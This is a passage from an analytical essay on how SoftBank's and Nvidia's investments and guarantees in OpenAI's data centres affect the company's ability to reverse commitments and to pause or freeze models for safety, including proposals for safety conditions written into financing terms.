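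The condition that OpenAI reorganise by a certain date was unusually clear, and both sides knew how much money depended on it. But it protected SoftBank only against a failure to reorganise. OpenAI could have met it while its sales were falling or its newest model was unsafe. By December, SoftBank probably had little wish to invest less anyway, because it had agreed in March to invest at a valuation of $260 billion. Two months after the final payment, investors accepted a valuation of $730 billion.

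SoftBank also invested in that later round, this time in instalments set only by date. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) schedules payments of $10 billion each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026, subject to "customary closing conditions". The announcement gives SoftBank no other right to pay less if OpenAI does badly. The instalments gave SoftBank time to raise the money, much of which it borrowed. SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes a $40 billion loan facility, mainly for this purpose.

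### Nvidia's hundred billion dollars

Nvidia's plan looked more like the staged project in the example. In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". The gigawatts refer to the data centres' electricity supply, and OpenAI intended to build at least ten gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's equipment. If the full $100 billion were split evenly over ten gigawatts, Nvidia would invest $10 billion for each. OpenAI expected the first gigawatt to be running in the second half of 2026.

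A letter of intent records a plan that either side can usually abandon. More than two months later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage (Roytburg, 2025). In February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026)).

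Nvidia then invested a smaller sum in a round that also included SoftBank and Amazon. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon. All three had paid in full by 2 October, according to IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Information. Their $110 billion made up about 90% of the round.

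The letter had allowed Nvidia to walk away from all $100 billion, so it was of little use to OpenAI, which couldn't safely build on money that might never come. The $30 billion was firmer and arrived sooner. At an even $10 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would have owed perhaps its first $10 billion by October 2026, but it had already paid $30 billion. The total was smaller, but Nvidia had given up the chance to see each gigawatt working before paying for the next.

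### The guarantee that Nvidia cut in half

Nvidia regained some of that flexibility in Ohio. SB Energy, backed by SoftBank, is developing a very large data centre campus there, with OpenAI as the tenant. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted a stronger company to guarantee its payments. In July 2026, news came out that Nvidia might guarantee up to $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day as investors worried about circular financing, in which a supplier helps to pay for its own sales (Fortune (2026)).

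Three weeks later Nvidia had reduced the plan to less than $120 billion. It would support half of the project and decide about the rest later. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, cites The Wall Street Journal's explanation that Nvidia wanted to address investors' concerns about its risk, and points out that nothing about the campus had changed. Nobody had set a share price at which Nvidia would reconsider. Its shareholders objected before it signed anything, while the plan was still easy to change.

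Nvidia (2026) disclosed the final terms in its August quarterly report. The guarantees cover up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations on about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. They take effect in nine phases, starting in 2028, as SB Energy completes the buildings. Nvidia pays only after certain defaults by OpenAI, and the amount at risk generally falls over each 20-year lease. The guarantees can end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia also has the option to support another 3.8 gigawatts.

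This is a staged commitment with a real right to stop. Nvidia can see whether OpenAI fills the first buildings and pays the rent before it decides about the others. The guarantees also have a clear exit condition, though Nvidia's report doesn't specify what rating would be satisfactory. However, Nvidia can stop only between the two halves. The nine phases give it no right to withdraw from the first 4.25 gigawatts if the outlook for AI worsens after 2026.

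### Which parts of a data centre can be reversed

The owner of a data centre, its tenant and their suppliers make separate investments, and some are much easier to abandon than others.

| Part | A way out | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for components | Cancel or postpone them before they become firm | Any charge for the change |
| Chips | Sell them or rent them to other customers | The value they have lost since newer chips appeared |
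| Lease | Find another tenant, if the contract allows it | Rent until the new tenant starts paying, and any discount |
| Power contract | Resell the power, if the contract allows it | Any minimum payment |
| Building and grid connection | Sell or relet them where they stand | Money spent on features that the next user doesn't need |

Purchase commitments can be large even when they are flexible. In a single quarter of 2026, Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion. Nvidia says it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these agreements before placing firm orders, possibly at a cost. It has less freedom to do so as a supplier gets closer to delivering.

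Some contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that customers pay for a minimum amount whether or not they use it. Nvidia has accepted a milder version in agreements worth $36 billion with companies that rent out computing power. It has promised to buy their capacity, but it owes less as other customers use that capacity. Such a commitment is therefore more expensive to leave when demand is weak.

According to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, the Ohio site should last through several generations of equipment, each bringing Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. OpenAI can therefore buy chips in stages, deciding every few years whether to buy the next generation. The lease runs for 20 years, whatever OpenAI decides.

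If OpenAI leaves, Nvidia expects to find another tenant because so many companies use its equipment. That is plausible if OpenAI fails for reasons of its own, for example because customers prefer a competitor, which would then need more computing power and might well take over the buildings. But OpenAI is also likely to fail if demand for AI falls generally, and then other tenants would be leaving their own buildings. Nvidia would be selling fewer chips in the same year it had to pay on its guarantees.

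In the worked example, the right to resell for 60 million is worth 9.1 million only if somebody has promised to pay 60. If the company merely hopes to find a buyer, and bad news reduces the value of every such project to 40 million, the chance to resell is worth nothing. Nvidia has made a promise of this sort in Ohio. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares it to a car lease in which a guarantor promises that the car will still be worth a set amount and covers any shortfall. In the example, the guarantor would have to add 20 million in the bad case, at an expected cost today of 9.1 million, exactly what the investor gains. The guarantee makes the project reversible for the investor by moving the loss to the guarantor. In return, Nvidia gets a site that will use its equipment almost exclusively.

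### Whether sunk money discourages a safety freeze

Companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI might be less willing to stop when a model proves dangerous. This claim has two versions, which rest on different evidence.

One is psychological. Barry Staw tested it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which business students divided research money between parts of an imaginary company. Students who had chosen a part that then did badly gave it more additional money than students who had inherited the same poor result. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. As with the weapons programmes, money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, but people who approved the spending want to be proved right. An experiment with students and imaginary money can't show how strong the effect is in an AI company's boardroom, but it does suggest that the executive who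 signed a data centre contract should not be the only person deciding whether to freeze the model that will use it.

The other version does not assume that managers are irrational. Suppose a company earns 100 million a week from a model and spends 80 million a week running it. If switching the model off saved 70 million of that spending, a week's stop would cost the company 30 million. If take-or-pay contracts meant that it saved nothing, the stop would cost 100 million. For a fault that would cause a loss of 1 billion, the rule for when to stop (p > C/L) gives a threshold of 3% in the first case and 10% in the second, so the contracts make the company slower to stop.

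The cost of a freeze also depends on what else the machines can do. If the chips in Ohio cost $150 billion and last five years, idling them all for two weeks would waste about $1.2 billion of their value. But a company that pauses training can use many of the same chips to serve customers, so a freeze on training is much cheaper than a freeze on using a model if enough customers are waiting.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence against the simple form of the claim. By August its existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's equipment, yet it paused training twice that summer and autumn and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. SoftBank still paid its last $10 billion, due three days later, because the payment depended mainly on a date. Nvidia also completed its payments.

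The pauses were an easy test, though, because they lasted weeks, OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and the first Ohio building won't be ready until 2028. A freeze of several months in 2031, with rent due on all nine phases, would be much harder. If it cut OpenAI's revenue so far that the company missed its rent, Nvidia would have to pay under the guarantee and would then have a strong interest in the freeze ending early.

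SoftBank might also apply pressure because of its own debts. Its policy is to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times, and below 35% even in an emergency. For example, a company with holdings of 100 and net debt of 20 would reach 25% if its holdings lost a fifth of their value. SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $110 billion at the latest round's valuation of $852 billion, and it revalues the shares every quarter. A long freeze that lowered OpenAI's estimated value could therefore push SoftBank towards its limit within months. There is no public evidence that SoftBank has asked OpenAI to keep a model in service for this reason.

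The 2025 restructuring is still the clearest case of finance changing OpenAI's timetable. The restructuring was a demanding condition for a large payment, and OpenAI completed it about two months before the deadline. The case is not evidence of what OpenAI would have done if meeting the deadline had required it to ignore a fault.

### Safety conditions in the money itself

If a payment can depend on a company's legal structure, it can also depend on safety. Something close to this happened in 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to oppose the restructuring that SoftBank's money depended on. That October she required, among other conditions, that a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent have the power to halt the release of a model, even one within the company's own risk thresholds. SoftBank hadn't asked for this, but its deadline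 gave OpenAI a reason to reach an agreement with the officials who had.

An investor could write such a condition directly, for example by releasing a payment only after an outside auditor had confirmed that OpenAI paused every training run in which staff couldn't dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. The auditor should check whether the company followed the procedure, not whether it had any alerts, because a company that would lose $10 billion for reporting an incident has a strong incentive not to look for one.

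Deadlines also need care, because a company that pauses can lose a payment that depends on progress. Suppose a company will lose $10 billion if it doesn't finish a data centre by December, and a month's safety pause would make it late. If the fault it suspects would cause a loss of $100 billion, and the company weighs only this against the lost payment, it should pause only if the probability of the fault exceeds 10%. If the contract instead extends the deadline by the length of the pause, the company receives the money a month late. At 10% interest, that delay costs about $83 million, which lowers the threshold to below 0.1%. SoftBank's 2025 agreement already allowed an extension in certain circumstances, so the idea would not be new to investors. They would need somebody independent to confirm that the pause was for safety, or a company that was late for other reasons could claim the same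 extension.

Finding an investor who wants these terms is harder. Shareholders gain when OpenAI launches a successful model, and Nvidia also gains when OpenAI buys chips to run it, but people outside these companies would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. An investor who insists on strict conditions may also lose the deal to one who doesn't. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring similar conditions in every large AI financing.

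Timing limits what even a willing investor can do. By early October, SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon had paid everything they promised in the 2026 round, so they can no longer withhold any of it. Nvidia still has its option on the second half of the Ohio campus, and it could announce now what safety record OpenAI would need before Nvidia guarantees another 3.8 gigawatts. OpenAI would then have time to meet the condition before either company depends on Nvidia's decision.
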